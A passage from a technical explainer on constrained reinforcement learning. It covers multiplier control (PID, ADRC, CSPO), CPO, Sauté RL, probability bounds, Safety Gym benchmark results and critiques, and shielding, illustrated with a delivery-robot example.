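Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose state-augmented training, which makes λ an input to the policy. During training, the algorithm samples many values of λ and trains a single network to act well for each. During deployment, the agent keeps updating λ from the costs it incurs, so λ tracks how far the agent is over or under its limit, and the network changes its behaviour accordingly. A delivery robot trained this way would take Middle, exceed its allowance, then take Slow, and so on.

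The ordinary method could also keep learning after deployment, but it would have to relearn its policy each time λ crossed a threshold. In a run on the two-site problem, its policy switched about 8,000 updates after one multiplier passed 1, and violations accumulated during the delay. The augmented policy switched at once. In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs. That test had no reward besides the requirements, so it doesn't show how much reward the method gives up in practice. The guarantee is also limited to the long-run average.

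### Why λ overshoots, and how PID control damps it

The swings are larger when the policy is a neural network, because it changes gradually instead of switching routes instantly like the robot in the table. λ rises as long as cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as cost returns to the limit. The high λ then pushes cost well below the limit, and λ falls until cost exceeds the limit again.

The robot's case is simple enough to solve. Let p be the probability of taking Middle, with Slow the only alternative. The robot's return is 4 + 4p and its cost is 2p, so the Lagrangian rises with p at the rate 4 − 2λ. If p follows this slope gradually and λ follows the excess cost, then

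dp/dt = 4 − 2λ, and dλ/dt = η(2p − 1).

Differentiating the first equation and inserting the second gives

d²p/dt² = −4η(p − ½).

This is the equation of a frictionless pendulum. p swings around the correct value of ½ forever, as long as it stays between 0 and 1. In general there may be some friction, depending on the curvature of the return and the cost, but here both are straight lines, so there is none.

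Stooke and colleagues add friction by borrowing from control engineering. The usual update makes λ proportional to the accumulated excess, which engineers call integral control. PID control adds a proportional term for the current excess and a derivative term for the latest increase in cost:

λ = K_P (C − d) + K_I · (accumulated excess) + K_D · (latest rise in C),

with λ set to zero if the sum is negative. The three K's are gains that the designer chooses. In the robot's equation, the proportional term adds −4K_P · dp/dt, a drag that grows with the speed of the swing, and p settles at ½. The derivative term raises λ while cost is climbing, even before it reaches the limit. It ignores falls in cost. The integral term has to stay, because at the solution the excess is zero and cost is steady, and only the accumulated excess can then hold λ at 2.

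They tested this on four tasks in Safety Gym, with simulated robots ranging from a simple point to a four-legged walker with 12 joints. Adding the proportional term lowered the total violations over a training run on all four tasks for most settings of K_I. A high K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but λ then swung between extremes and final returns fell. With the proportional term, the walker kept high returns with few violations, which the ordinary method did not achieve at any K_I they tried. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in a test on another walking task.

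In these experiments, part of the reward lost to safety came from poor control of λ, and better control recovered that part without loosening the limit.

### Tracking disturbances and scaling corrections

PID gains that work on one task may fail on another. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) to make λ less dependent on tuning. The method treats noise and the drift caused by a changing policy as a single unknown disturbance to the cost. It estimates this disturbance from recent costs, using a running calculation called an observer, and adjusts λ to compensate.

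They also tighten the limit gradually. If cost starts at C₀ and isn't yet changing, the target after t updates is

d + (C₀ − d)(1 + kt)e^(−kt),

where k sets the speed. For a robot that starts on Fast with a limit of 1 and k = 0.1, the target is 3.9 near-collisions after 10 updates, 1.8 after 30 and 1.2 after 50. This deliberately tolerates violations early in training to avoid a violent correction.

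The formula for λ is PID control that tracks the moving target, plus a term for the target's curvature. The observer links the three PID gains through one setting, which the algorithm can calculate from the measured costs.

The paper's headline claim is that ADRC reduces violations by up to 74%, their size by up to 89% and average cost by up to 67%. These figures match the gains over PID control from the best of several settings on one task, in which a simulated racing car drives to a goal. The gains were smaller in the main comparison, which combines four learning algorithms with two tasks. There, ADRC cut the share of training spent above the limit by 3% to 42% relative to PID control.

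The gradual target seems to account for much of the benefit. On the racing-car task, PPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm, was above the limit for 33% of training with full ADRC, 65% without the gradual target, 54% without the observer setting, and 79% with PID control.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a simulated swimmer, reducing violations did not always reduce final reward. With PPO, ADRC lowered average cost from 22.4 to 16.8 and reward from 30.1 to 29.4. With TRPO, an older algorithm that limits the size of each policy change, ADRC lowered cost from 21.3 to 19.0 and raised reward from 28.7 to 36.3.

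Constraint-sensitive policy optimisation adjusts the strength of the correction to how quickly cost responds to a change in the policy. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, start from the smallest change in the policy's parameters θ that would bring cost back to the limit, if cost were a straight-line function of θ:

Δθ = −(C − d) ∇C / ‖∇C‖².

The gradient ∇C gives the direction in which cost rises fastest and how steeply it rises. If the robot always takes Middle, its cost exceeds the limit by 1 and changes by 2 for each unit of p. The formula then lowers p by ½, which reaches the best mixture in one step. The more steeply cost responds, the smaller the step needed.

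Since estimates are noisy, CSPO aims to remove only a fraction α of the excess at a time. It does so by using a larger multiplier whenever cost is above the limit:

λ + α(C − d)/‖∇C‖².

The extra term resembles the proportional term in PID control, with a gain that adapts to the slope. It is zero when the policy is within its limit, so it does not change which policies solve the original problem.

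Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine simulated tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs per task. On all four navigation tasks, CSPO had the highest return among the methods that kept to the limit. On PointGoal, where a point robot drives to goals past hazards, it scored 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, while the ordinary Lagrangian method scored 21.8 at a cost of 22.0. A method with a similar correction but no scaling for slope scored 23.1, so the scaling added only about 3% there. But on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner with a penalty for excessive speed, CSPO scored 2,008, while PID control and another baseline scored about 2,800 and 2,870, also within the limit.

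In the same comparison, PID control was unreliable across tasks. It earned about 50% more return than the ordinary Lagrangian method on HalfCheetah but less than a third as much on PointGoal. CSPO also needs tuning. Its experiments used α = 0.85 for the walking, running and swimming tasks and 0.3 for navigation, though the CSPO paper also proposes a rule that sets α from the size of the violation. According to the paper, the correction becomes less reliable when costs are rare or change abruptly, because the estimated gradient is then noisy.

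### Limiting each policy update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, solves a small constrained problem at every update instead of adjusting λ over many updates. From the current policy πₖ it looks for a new policy π that solves

maximise R̂(π), subject to Ĉ(π) ≤ d and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ.

R̂ and Ĉ are predictions of the new policy's return and cost from data that the old policy collected. For cost, the prediction is

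Ĉ(π) = C(πₖ) + E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ).

A(s, a) is the cost advantage, the extra total cost the agent should expect from taking action a in state s instead of following the old policy there. The average uses the states the old policy visited and the actions the new one would take. This works only if the two policies visit similar states, so D, a measure of the difference between their action probabilities, must stay below δ. The policies that satisfy this condition form the trust region.

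Sometimes no policy in the trust region meets the limit, for example when the robot starts out taking Fast almost every time. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and reduces predicted cost. If recovery moved probability only from Fast to Slow, the robot would meet a cost limit of 1 once it took Fast on one shift in five, and it would average 5.2 parcels. Later updates could replace this mixture with an equal mix of Slow and Middle, which has the same cost and earns 6.

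CPO comes with a bound on how far one update can exceed the limit. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, whose method builds on CPO, give a bound of this kind on average cost:

C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + a · √(2δ) · γ/(1 − γ)²,

where a is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the factor multiplying a is about 1,400. Even if a is only 0.1, the bound allows a cost 140 above the limit. It also leaves out errors in estimating costs and advantages from a finite number of episodes.

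In practice, CPO sometimes exceeds the limit and sometimes stays well below it. In the comparison by Belouadah and colleagues, its cost on PointGoal was 26.9, above the limit of 25. On Ant, a four-legged walker, its cost was only 19.6, and it earned a reward of 3,056, about 5% less than CSPO. Each update also takes more computation, partly because CPO tries progressively shorter steps until one is acceptable. Stooke and colleagues note that simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better in the original Safety Gym tests.

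*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) replaces the single limit with an allowance for every state. In each state, the immediate cost plus the discounted expected allowance of the next state may not exceed the current allowance. If the allowance at the start is at most d, so is the expected total cost. The algorithm can check each policy change against these local conditions, and unlike CPO it can learn from data that older policies collected. However, badly chosen allowances may exclude the best safe policy, which lowers reward with no gain in safety. Approximation errors can still produce violations, so the method includes a recovery step that lowers cost.

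### Keeping every episode within budget

All these methods limit an average. Sauté RL sets a limit on the total cost of every episode, by telling the agent how much of its allowance is left. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at d and changes after each step according to

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ_c,

where γ_c is the discount factor for cost. They set it to 1 in their experiments, so z is simply d minus the cost so far. Once z falls below zero, the agent receives a large fixed penalty n at every step in place of its usual reward. The rest is ordinary reinforcement learning. In theory, an infinite penalty gives the best policy that stays within budget with probability one, provided such a policy exists.

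Suppose the delivery robot passes the junction twice per shift, and each shortcut there still gains one parcel but now causes a near-collision only half the time. If the limit is an average of one near-collision per shift, the robot can take the shortcut both times and gain two parcels, but a quarter of its shifts will have two near-collisions. If no shift may have more than one, a robot that tracks its remaining budget takes the first shortcut, and takes the second only if the first caused no near-collision. It gains 1.5 parcels on average, half a parcel less than under the average limit. A robot that didn't know its remaining budget could take only one shortcut per shift and would gain one parcel.

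In a double-pendulum experiment, Sootla and colleagues removed z, which tracks the budget, from the state but kept the penalty. The agent then left much of its budget unused and did much worse at its task. With z in the state, one network can also handle different limits. They trained it on budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, and it stayed within budgets of 40 and 80 without retraining.

Sootla and colleagues trained each method five times and ran each trained policy for 100 episodes. On a single-pendulum task, versions of three standard algorithms with a tracked budget stayed within it in every episode, while the Lagrangian versions and CPO exceeded it in some episodes. On the double pendulum, the Lagrangian method and CPO met the limit only on average, staying under it from some starting positions and exceeding it from others. Two algorithms that learn a model of the environment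 became safe on the single pendulum but lost some performance.

Results with a point robot in Safety Gym were more mixed. The budget equalled the average cost of an agent with no constraint, so a limit on average cost should, in principle, not have reduced reward. Sauté still earned a lower average reward than the Lagrangian method. Most episodes earned the same reward, but in a few the agent put safety so far ahead of the task that the average fell. A few others exceeded the budget, because a trained network with a finite penalty only approximates the theoretical policy. A larger penalty does not always help. On the double pendulum, raising the penalty n to 10,000 or more produced extra violations, which the authors attribute to numerical problems.

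They also tested PID control and found that it steadied training but ended with results similar to those of the ordinary Lagrangian method. This is expected because PID control changes how λ is updated but keeps the same limit on the average.

Sauté does not prevent violations during training. It may also be too strict for environments where bad luck can make a policy exceed any budget. If pedestrians occasionally step in front of the robot on every route, no policy can guarantee a shift without near-collisions.

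### Bounding the chance of a high cost

A designer who can accept rare violations may prefer to limit their probability, for example by requiring the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds ℓ to be at most ε. Learning directly from whether each episode broke the limit is difficult when ε is small. If ε is 1%, 100 episodes from a policy that just meets this requirement contain about one violation. Conditional value at risk has a similar weakness because its estimate depends on the worst few episodes.

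Tangri and Calliess use the mean μ and standard deviation σ of total cost, which they can estimate from all episodes. Cantelli's inequality states that, for any distribution and any x > 0,

P(cost − μ ≥ x) ≤ σ²/(σ² + x²).

Setting x to ℓ − μ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most ε gives the condition

μ + σ√(1/ε − 1) ≤ ℓ.

Average cost must therefore stay 3 standard deviations below the limit for ε = 10% and almost 10 below it for ε = 1%.

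Their algorithm, Canary, enforces this condition with updates like those of CPO. To estimate σ, it needs the average of squared total cost, which isn't a sum of per-step costs, so Canary adds the cost so far to the state, much as Sauté adds the remaining budget. If no nearby policy can bring average cost below ℓ, a recovery step lowers the average. If the average is fine but the margin is too small, Canary tries to widen the margin instead. Once a nearby policy can meet both conditions, Canary returns to maximising reward. In Tangri and Calliess's tests on three benchmark tasks, only Canary reliably met the probability limit on all three during training.

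The inequality holds for every possible distribution, so a condition based on it rules out many policies that are safe enough. Suppose near-collisions on each route follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent rare events, and the owner allows more than five in at most 10% of shifts. The condition then requires the mean plus three standard deviations to be at most 5. On Middle, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.41, which gives 2 + 3 × 1.41 = 6.2, so Middle fails. Yet its actual chance of more than five near-collisions is under 2%, well within the owner's limit. A robot confined to one route would have to take Detour and deliver 2.5 fewer parcels per shift.

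Every policy that meets the Cantelli condition also meets the matching limit on conditional value at risk, and every policy that meets that limit also meets the probability limit. The best achievable reward is therefore lowest under the Cantelli condition and highest under the probability limit. A designer who chooses the Cantelli condition gives up this difference in reward for a condition that an algorithm can estimate reliably from a modest number of episodes.

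## What benchmarks measured when limits were tightened

A drop in reward on a benchmark combines the reward lost to the limit itself, which V*(d) describes, with the reward lost to shortcomings in the training method. Readers can separate the two in only some of the published results.

### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Much of the evidence comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that Ray and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its three robots are Point, which turns and moves on a flat plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. In the Goal task, the robot travels to a series of target positions. In Button, it presses the one that is lit among several buttons, and in Push, it moves a box to a target.

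Depending on the task, the robot incurs the usual cost of 1 for each step on which it enters a marked hazard zone, presses the wrong button, or touches a fragile vase, a fixed pillar or a "gremlin" (an object that moves around the arena). A light touch incurs the same cost as a collision at full speed. Level 1 tasks contain some of these elements, and level 2 tasks contain many more. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a robot can't succeed by memorising a route.

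Safety Gym sets no cost limit, because Ray and colleagues regard the limit as the designer's choice. In their experiments they used a limit of 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, which allows the robot to be unsafe on 2.5% of steps. Later studies have often used the same limit.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the maintained successor to Safety Gym. It adds a racing car, a four-legged robot called Ant, and new tasks. In Circle, the robot gets the most reward by following a circle that lies partly outside the permitted area. In the Velocity tasks, six walking, hopping and swimming robots get more reward for moving faster but incur a cost when they exceed a speed limit.

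### What a limit of 25 took away

Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm three times on each of 18 tasks. This table gives each algorithm's final return as a share of what PPO earned with no limit. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian are PPO and TRPO with a multiplier that changes during training.

| Tasks | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 24% | 33% | 78% |
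| Level 1 | 35% | 51% | 95% |
| Level 2 | 13% | 15% | 62% |
| Point robot only | 35% | 57% | 101% |
| Doggo only | 0% | 5% | 55% |

CPO's returns look much better, but it exceeded the cost limit on nearly every task. Averaged over all 18 tasks, its cost above the limit was 59% of PPO's, compared with 2% to 3% for the two Lagrangian methods.

The Lagrangian methods lost far more reward at level 2 than at level 1. The limit was 25 at both levels, but level 2 has more hazards, so the robot has to give up more reward to stay within the limit.

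The Doggo results probably reflect the difficulty of training more than the effect of safety on reward. PPO taught Doggo to walk and score well without a limit, but the Lagrangian methods, which had to meet one, produced robots that earned almost nothing. A robot has to learn to walk before it can earn anything. Ray and colleagues report that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn safe walking, but do not claim that it is impossible.

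The percentages also depend on the baseline. On the Point tasks, unconstrained TRPO's return was 44% higher than PPO's. TRPO-Lagrangian's return was therefore 57% of PPO's but only 39% of unconstrained TRPO's.

Ji and colleagues ran eight constrained methods on a larger set of tasks, again with a cost limit of 25. Four tasks show how much the results vary. In each cell, the first number is reward as a multiple of PPO's and the second is cost as a multiple of the limit, so a second number above 1 means the method exceeded the limit. RCPO is another method that adjusts a multiplier.

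| Task | PPO, no limit | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | RCPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid Velocity | 1.00 / 38.42 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 2.38 | 0.68 / 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.01 |
| PointGoal1 | 1.00 / 1.93 | 0.47 / 1.50 | 0.72 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.99 | 0.78 / 1.10 |
| CarButton1 | 1.00 / 16.09 | 0.01 / 0.47 | −0.04 / 1.08 | −0.19 / 1.73 | 0.08 / 1.75 |
| PointPush1 | 1.00 / 2.31 | 0.98 / 1.33 | 0.85 / 1.00 | 5.30 / 0.94 | 2.22 / 0.80 |

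On Humanoid Velocity, the robot lost a little over a quarter of its reward. CPO had almost no cost there and earned about as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian, whose cost was three-quarters of the limit, so tightening the limit further would apparently reduce reward only slightly.

On CarButton1, by contrast, only two of the eight constrained methods met the limit, and neither earned more than 1% of PPO's reward. These results don't show whether meeting the limit requires giving up this much reward or whether a better method could meet it and earn more.

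### When the constrained agent earns more

On PointPush1, where the robot pushes a box past hazard zones, RCPO met the limit and earned 5.3 times as much reward as PPO did with no limit. CPO also met the limit and earned more than twice as much as PPO. On two other navigation tasks out of 20, CarPush1 and RacecarGoal1, TRPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit and earned 38% and 19% more than PPO.

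Removing a limit never lowers the best achievable return, so RCPO could not have outscored unconstrained PPO if training always found the best policy. RCPO's result therefore shows that PPO reached at most 19% of the return available on PointPush1.

One possible reason is the underlying learning algorithm. RCPO and CPO, as implemented in this comparison, compute the direction of each update much as TRPO does, and TRPO had already outperformed PPO on the Point tasks of Safety Gym. But TRPO-Lagrangian does too, and it earned only 0.85 on PointPush1. The cost signal may also have helped by steering the robot away from behaviour that was both unsafe and unproductive, or RCPO may have had some lucky runs. The published averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because Ji and colleagues give no spread for them.

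The same problem affects tasks where constrained agents earned less than PPO. If PPO also fell well short of the best unconstrained return on those tasks, the limit may have reduced the achievable return by more than the table suggests. A constrained method may also have fallen short of the best return within its limit, which would make the reduction look too large. A normalised reward of 0.7 therefore does not estimate V*(25) as a share of the best unconstrained return.

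### A limit of zero

A limit of 25 makes little sense when each violation represents a serious accident. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) set the limit to zero for ten existing methods and compared them with a new one.

At each update, SB-TRPO calculates the largest possible cost reduction within the trust region. It requires only a fraction of that reduction, 75% in the main tests, and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. Requiring the full reduction would give CPO's recovery step.

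Wagner and colleagues use a two-state example to show why the full reduction can be harmful. One action in the first state leads to the second, which offers a safe, rewarding action and an unsafe one. CPO can lower its cost by choosing the safe action more often in the second state or by going there less often. Because some chance of the unsafe action always remains, CPO never enters the second state more often than the untrained policy did, and this caps its return. With finitely many states and actions, an idealised SB-TRPO avoids this limit and converges to the best reward among the policies with the lowest cost. The practical version relies on estimated gradients and has a weaker guarantee.

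The tests covered seven tasks, with five training runs per method. Five of the tasks were navigation tasks, all at level 2, and the table shows results for two of these. A clean episode is one with no violations. FOCOPS is similar to CPO but uses simpler updates.

| Method | Car Circle: reward | Cost | Clean episodes | Point Goal: reward | Cost | Clean episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 0.28 | 99% | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
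| CPO | 0.96 | 0.98 | 99% | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 13 | 18 | 81% | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 8.7 | 22 | 86% | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| FOCOPS | 8.4 | 3.9 | 96% | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |

On Car Circle, SB-TRPO earned nearly eight times as much reward as CPO at a lower safety cost. Videos show that CPO's car mostly moved back and forth near the centre, which limited its safety violations, and had not really learned to circle.

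No method came close to zero violations on Point Goal. C-TRPO, a variant of CPO, had the most episodes without a violation, at 88%, but its return was −2.5, which means the robot tended to move away from its targets. SB-TRPO offered a better compromise, but almost a third of its episodes still had a violation. Its average cost was 18 across all episodes, and episodes without a violation have zero cost, so the others must have averaged about 56, more than twice the usual limit of 25.

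SB-TRPO did not outperform other methods on every task. On Swimmer Velocity, P3O earned a reward of 110, compared with 49 for SB-TRPO, but 88% of its episodes had no violations, compared with 98% for SB-TRPO. Which result is better depends on how much a violation matters.

A limit of zero is particularly awkward for Lagrangian methods because cost can't be negative, so the multiplier can never fall. A small starting multiplier allows unsafe behaviour for a long time, while a large one can lead to lasting overcaution. Sparse costs add to the difficulty on Goal and Push because a robot that narrowly misses a hazard gets the same signal as one that stays far away.

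### Changing the limit itself

Comparing constrained agents with an unconstrained one measures only one step along the trade-off curve. Wagner and colleagues also ran four of the baselines under a limit of 15, so their results show how tightening the limit from 15 to zero affected each of those algorithms on the same task.

Their main measure is "safe reward", the average return with every episode that contains a violation counted as zero. Dividing it by the share of clean episodes recovers the average return of the clean ones. For Car Circle, this gives:

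| Method | Clean episodes, limit 15 | Clean episodes, limit 0 | Return when clean, limit 15 | Return when clean, limit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 44% | 81% | 15.5 | 13.6 |
| RCPO | 61% | 90% | 15.4 | 11.1 |
| CPO | 54% | 99% | 15.4 | 1.0 |
| C-TRPO | 69% | 97% | 15.9 | 0.6 |

All four methods earned about the same reward in clean episodes under the looser limit of 15. Under the tighter limit of zero, the loss in reward ranged from 12% for TRPO-Lagrangian to 96% for C-TRPO. The task was identical, so most of this range comes from the algorithms and how far each one complied. TRPO-Lagrangian lost the least reward, but its average cost under the tighter limit was 18, which exceeded even the looser one.

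SB-TRPO helps to separate the reward lost to safety from the reward lost to poor training here. It earned a reward of about 7.6 per clean episode, at a lower average cost than CPO. CPO's reward fell by 14.4 when the cost limit dropped from 15 to zero, and SB-TRPO's result shows that at least 6.6 of that loss was avoidable.

Wagner and colleagues conclude that on easier tasks, including this one, the looser limit made the baselines much less safe without substantially improving reward. The baselines did become much less safe, but the finding about reward is largely due to how safe reward treats violations. In episodes without violations, CPO's return was about 15 times higher under the looser limit. On Swimmer Velocity, almost every episode under a limit of 15 had at least one violation, so safe reward was close to zero regardless of the swimmer's return.

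The estimated minimum cost at which learning makes progress is around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks and around 10 on Point Push, but well below 1 on the Circle and Velocity tasks. A single limit of 15 is therefore demanding on the hardest navigation tasks and very loose on Circle and Velocity.

A sweep on a simulated racetrack gave a stranger result. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, trained a racing car to drive past eight concrete barricades. They used PPO-Lagrangian with extra signals from CLIP, a model that scores how well a camera image matches a written description, such as one of a car about to crash. They then varied the cost limit:

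| Limit | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 63.8 | 42.5 |
| 25 | 63.8 | 40.7 |
| 35 | 63.9 | 46.5 |

All three agents in this table exceeded their limits, with similar costs of roughly 40 to 47. Their returns therefore don't show V*(d), the best return achievable, at limits of 15, 25 or 35, and the drop of 0.1 in return when the limit was tightened from 35 to 15 is not evidence that safety is free. The differences in cost could also easily be due to chance. The runs at 15 and 35 used one seed each, meaning one training run with one set of random numbers, and the row for 25 matches an average over three seeds whose costs had a standard deviation of 6.1.

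In the run with a limit of 15, the cost was still above the limit when training stopped, so the update rule was still pushing the multiplier up. Longer training might have brought the cost down, or the policy might have been unable to reduce it even under a larger penalty.

The return probably stayed flat simply because most of it was a bonus that the car could collect under any limit. CLIP scored the camera view and added up to 0.1 to the reward on every step, or up to 100 over an episode of 1,000 steps. Plain PPO, without this bonus, earned only 1.3 on the same track. In later tests on unseen layouts, Tetteh and Fleming's method averaged a return of 0.07, evidently without the bonus. If so, almost all of the 63.8 came from how the camera view looked.

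This also weakens a comparison that Tetteh and Fleming draw from the sweep. Their method, which reduces CLIP's influence on images that are ambiguous to CLIP, earned 31.8 at a cost of 22.5. They argue that this result lies off the trade-off curve of ordinary PPO-Lagrangian, not at a stricter point on it. But no ordinary agent in the sweep had a cost near 22.5, so what one would earn there is unknown. Their method also shrinks the bonus itself, so part of the fall in return may be unrelated to how the car drives.

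### Ratios and averages that hide the limit

One way to summarise such results is to divide the percentage reduction in cost by the percentage reduction in reward. Ji and colleagues report that PPO-Lagrangian cut cost by 98% and reward by 45% on the Velocity tasks, which gives a ratio of about 2.2.

The 98% reduction in cost reflects the baseline more than the method. PPO's average cost on those tasks was almost 30 times the limit, so any agent that exactly met the limit would have reduced cost by 97%. On Swimmer Velocity, where PPO's cost was 6.6 times the limit, meeting the limit exactly would have reduced it by 85%.

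The delivery robot shows what else goes wrong. Taking Fast as the baseline, with its 10 parcels and 5 near-collisions, the ratios are:

| Policy | Cost removed | Reward lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 60% | 20% | 3.0 |
| Coin flip between Slow and Middle | 80% | 40% | 2.0 |
| Slow | 100% | 60% | 1.7 |

All three are the best possible policies under limits of 2, 1 and 0 respectively, yet the ratio makes Middle look nearly twice as good as Slow. Because V* is concave, the ratio measured from a baseline on the curve can only stay the same or fall as the limit tightens. A method tested under a loose limit can therefore look more efficient than an equally good one tested under a tight limit.

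A badly trained baseline distorts the ratio further. If the unconstrained robot had reached only 8.5 parcels with the same 5 near-collisions, Middle would lose 6% of the reward and its ratio would rise from 3 to about 10. On PointPush1, CPO removed 65% of PPO's cost and more than doubled its reward, which makes the ratio negative and meaningless.

Dividing reward by cost is worse. Ji and colleagues compare versions of the same algorithm by dividing average normalised reward by average normalised cost. For the delivery robot, the ratio of reward to cost is 2 for Fast, 4 for Middle, 5.5 for Detour and infinite for Slow. An owner with a cost limit of 2 who used this ratio would pick Detour over Middle and deliver 2.5 fewer parcels per shift, although both routes are within the limit.

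Averaging over tasks can also hide a violation. TRPO-Lagrangian's average cost on the six Velocity tasks was 0.98 times the limit, but its cost on Humanoid was 2.38 times the limit. Low costs on other tasks brought the average down. Listing the limit, return and measured cost for each task avoids these problems but makes the table longer.

### Seeds, bad episodes and harm during training

The same method can meet its safety limit in one training run and break it in another. Tetteh and Fleming trained their method five times on the barricaded track under a cost limit of 25. Returns ranged from 15.8 to 52.5 and costs from 16.1 to 32.6. Only the run with the highest return broke the limit, so a study with a single seed could have reached different conclusions about the car's speed and safety depending on the seed.

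Having few seeds also limits what a statistical test can show. A one-sided permutation test measures how often a random division of the runs would give a result at least as good as the observed one. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so the p-value can't be below 1/20, or 0.05, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. With five runs against three, the minimum falls to 1/56, or about 0.018.

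Different implementations of the same algorithm can vary as much as different algorithms. Ji and colleagues compared their version of PPO-Lagrangian with the one that accompanied Safety Gym, under the same limit. On Humanoid Velocity, both met it, but theirs earned 72% of PPO's reward and the older one 7%. Anyone who relied on the older code would have greatly overestimated how much reward must be given up to meet the limit on that task.

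Some episodes may also far exceed the cost limit even when the average is within it. On unseen layouts of the barricaded track, Tetteh and Fleming's method averaged a cost of 24.9, just under the limit of 25, but 18% of episodes exceeded the limit and 8% had a cost above 100. In one of the five runs, the average was 53.3 although only a fifth of episodes exceeded the limit, so those episodes must have averaged at least 166.

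Methods that end up safe can still cause a lot of harm during training. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, PPO-Lagrangian's final policies exceeded the cost limit by only 2.6% as much as PPO's, but its cost per step over the whole of training was about a quarter of PPO's. Swings in cost contribute to this harm. Ji and colleagues observed that PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training far above or far below the limit than CPO did, and that PID control reduced the time it spent far above.

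An agent that complied with the limit throughout training would still take many unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps each, so an agent that was unsafe on 2.5% of steps would take 250,000 unsafe ones. For Doggo, which trained for 100 million steps, the total would be 2.5 million. Wagner and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming training takes place in simulation or another controlled setting. Outside such settings, Ray and colleagues see a basic obstacle for algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, because these algorithms must keep running into hazards to learn about them.

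## How a shield decides which actions to block

Because a shield relies on a model of the environment, it can keep the agent away from hazards starting with the first step of training, whatever the reward function. But someone has to supply the model, and the shield's guarantees hold only if the model is correct.

### A game against the environment

The standard construction comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). One of the paper's examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if a valve is open. The agent controls the valve and tries to save energy.

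The designer first writes down the safety rules. For a tank controlled by a valve, the rules might be that the tank must never overflow or run dry, and that the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Both are safety properties in the technical sense, meaning that any violation shows up after finitely many steps. Designers usually write such rules in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "at the next step". A standard procedure then turns the rules into an automaton that tracks whatever they depend on, such as how recently the valve moved.

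The designer also supplies an abstraction, a simplified model of what the environment might do. For the tank, it describes how the water level can change with the valve open or closed. It has no probabilities and leaves out energy use, which doesn't affect safety.

An algorithm then combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game between the agent and the environment. The agent picks actions, and the environment picks any outcome the abstraction permits. The agent loses if it reaches an unsafe state. The game for the tank has 602 states.

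Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to solve such a game by working backwards:

1. Start with the set of unsafe states.
2. Add every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment has a response that leads into the set.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to add.

The states outside the final set form the winning region, from which the agent can stay safe forever. In each of these states, the shield allows exactly the actions that keep the agent in the winning region no matter how the environment responds.

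For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres and bring the level from 93 to 99. When the water runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it for three seconds could drain 3 litres. Both thresholds come from planning ahead and do not appear in the safety rules.

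For the delivery robot, every route except Slow can lead to a near-collision. A shield of this kind would therefore allow only Slow, as would a cost limit of zero.

### Menus and corrections

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A menu shield, also called a preemptive shield or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A correcting shield, also called a post-posed shield or post-shield, lets the agent choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

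Both types use the same winning region and block the same actions, but a menu shield needs a learning algorithm that can take a list of forbidden actions as input. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that PPO and deep Q-learning have versions that can. A correcting shield works even with an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield.

The designer of a correcting shield has to decide what replaces an unsafe action. In the basic version of Alshiekh and colleagues, the replacement is an arbitrary safe action fixed in advance. In a less intrusive version, the agent ranks several actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one, choosing an unranked action only if all the ranked ones are unsafe.

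Designers must also decide what the agent should learn from a correction. Suppose the robot proposes Fast and the shield sends it down Slow. The learning algorithm can penalize the proposal, but the final policy may still propose Fast. It can instead credit the proposal with the reward from Slow, but then the robot has no reason to stop proposing Fast. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training.

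### Why both guarantees hold at zero risk

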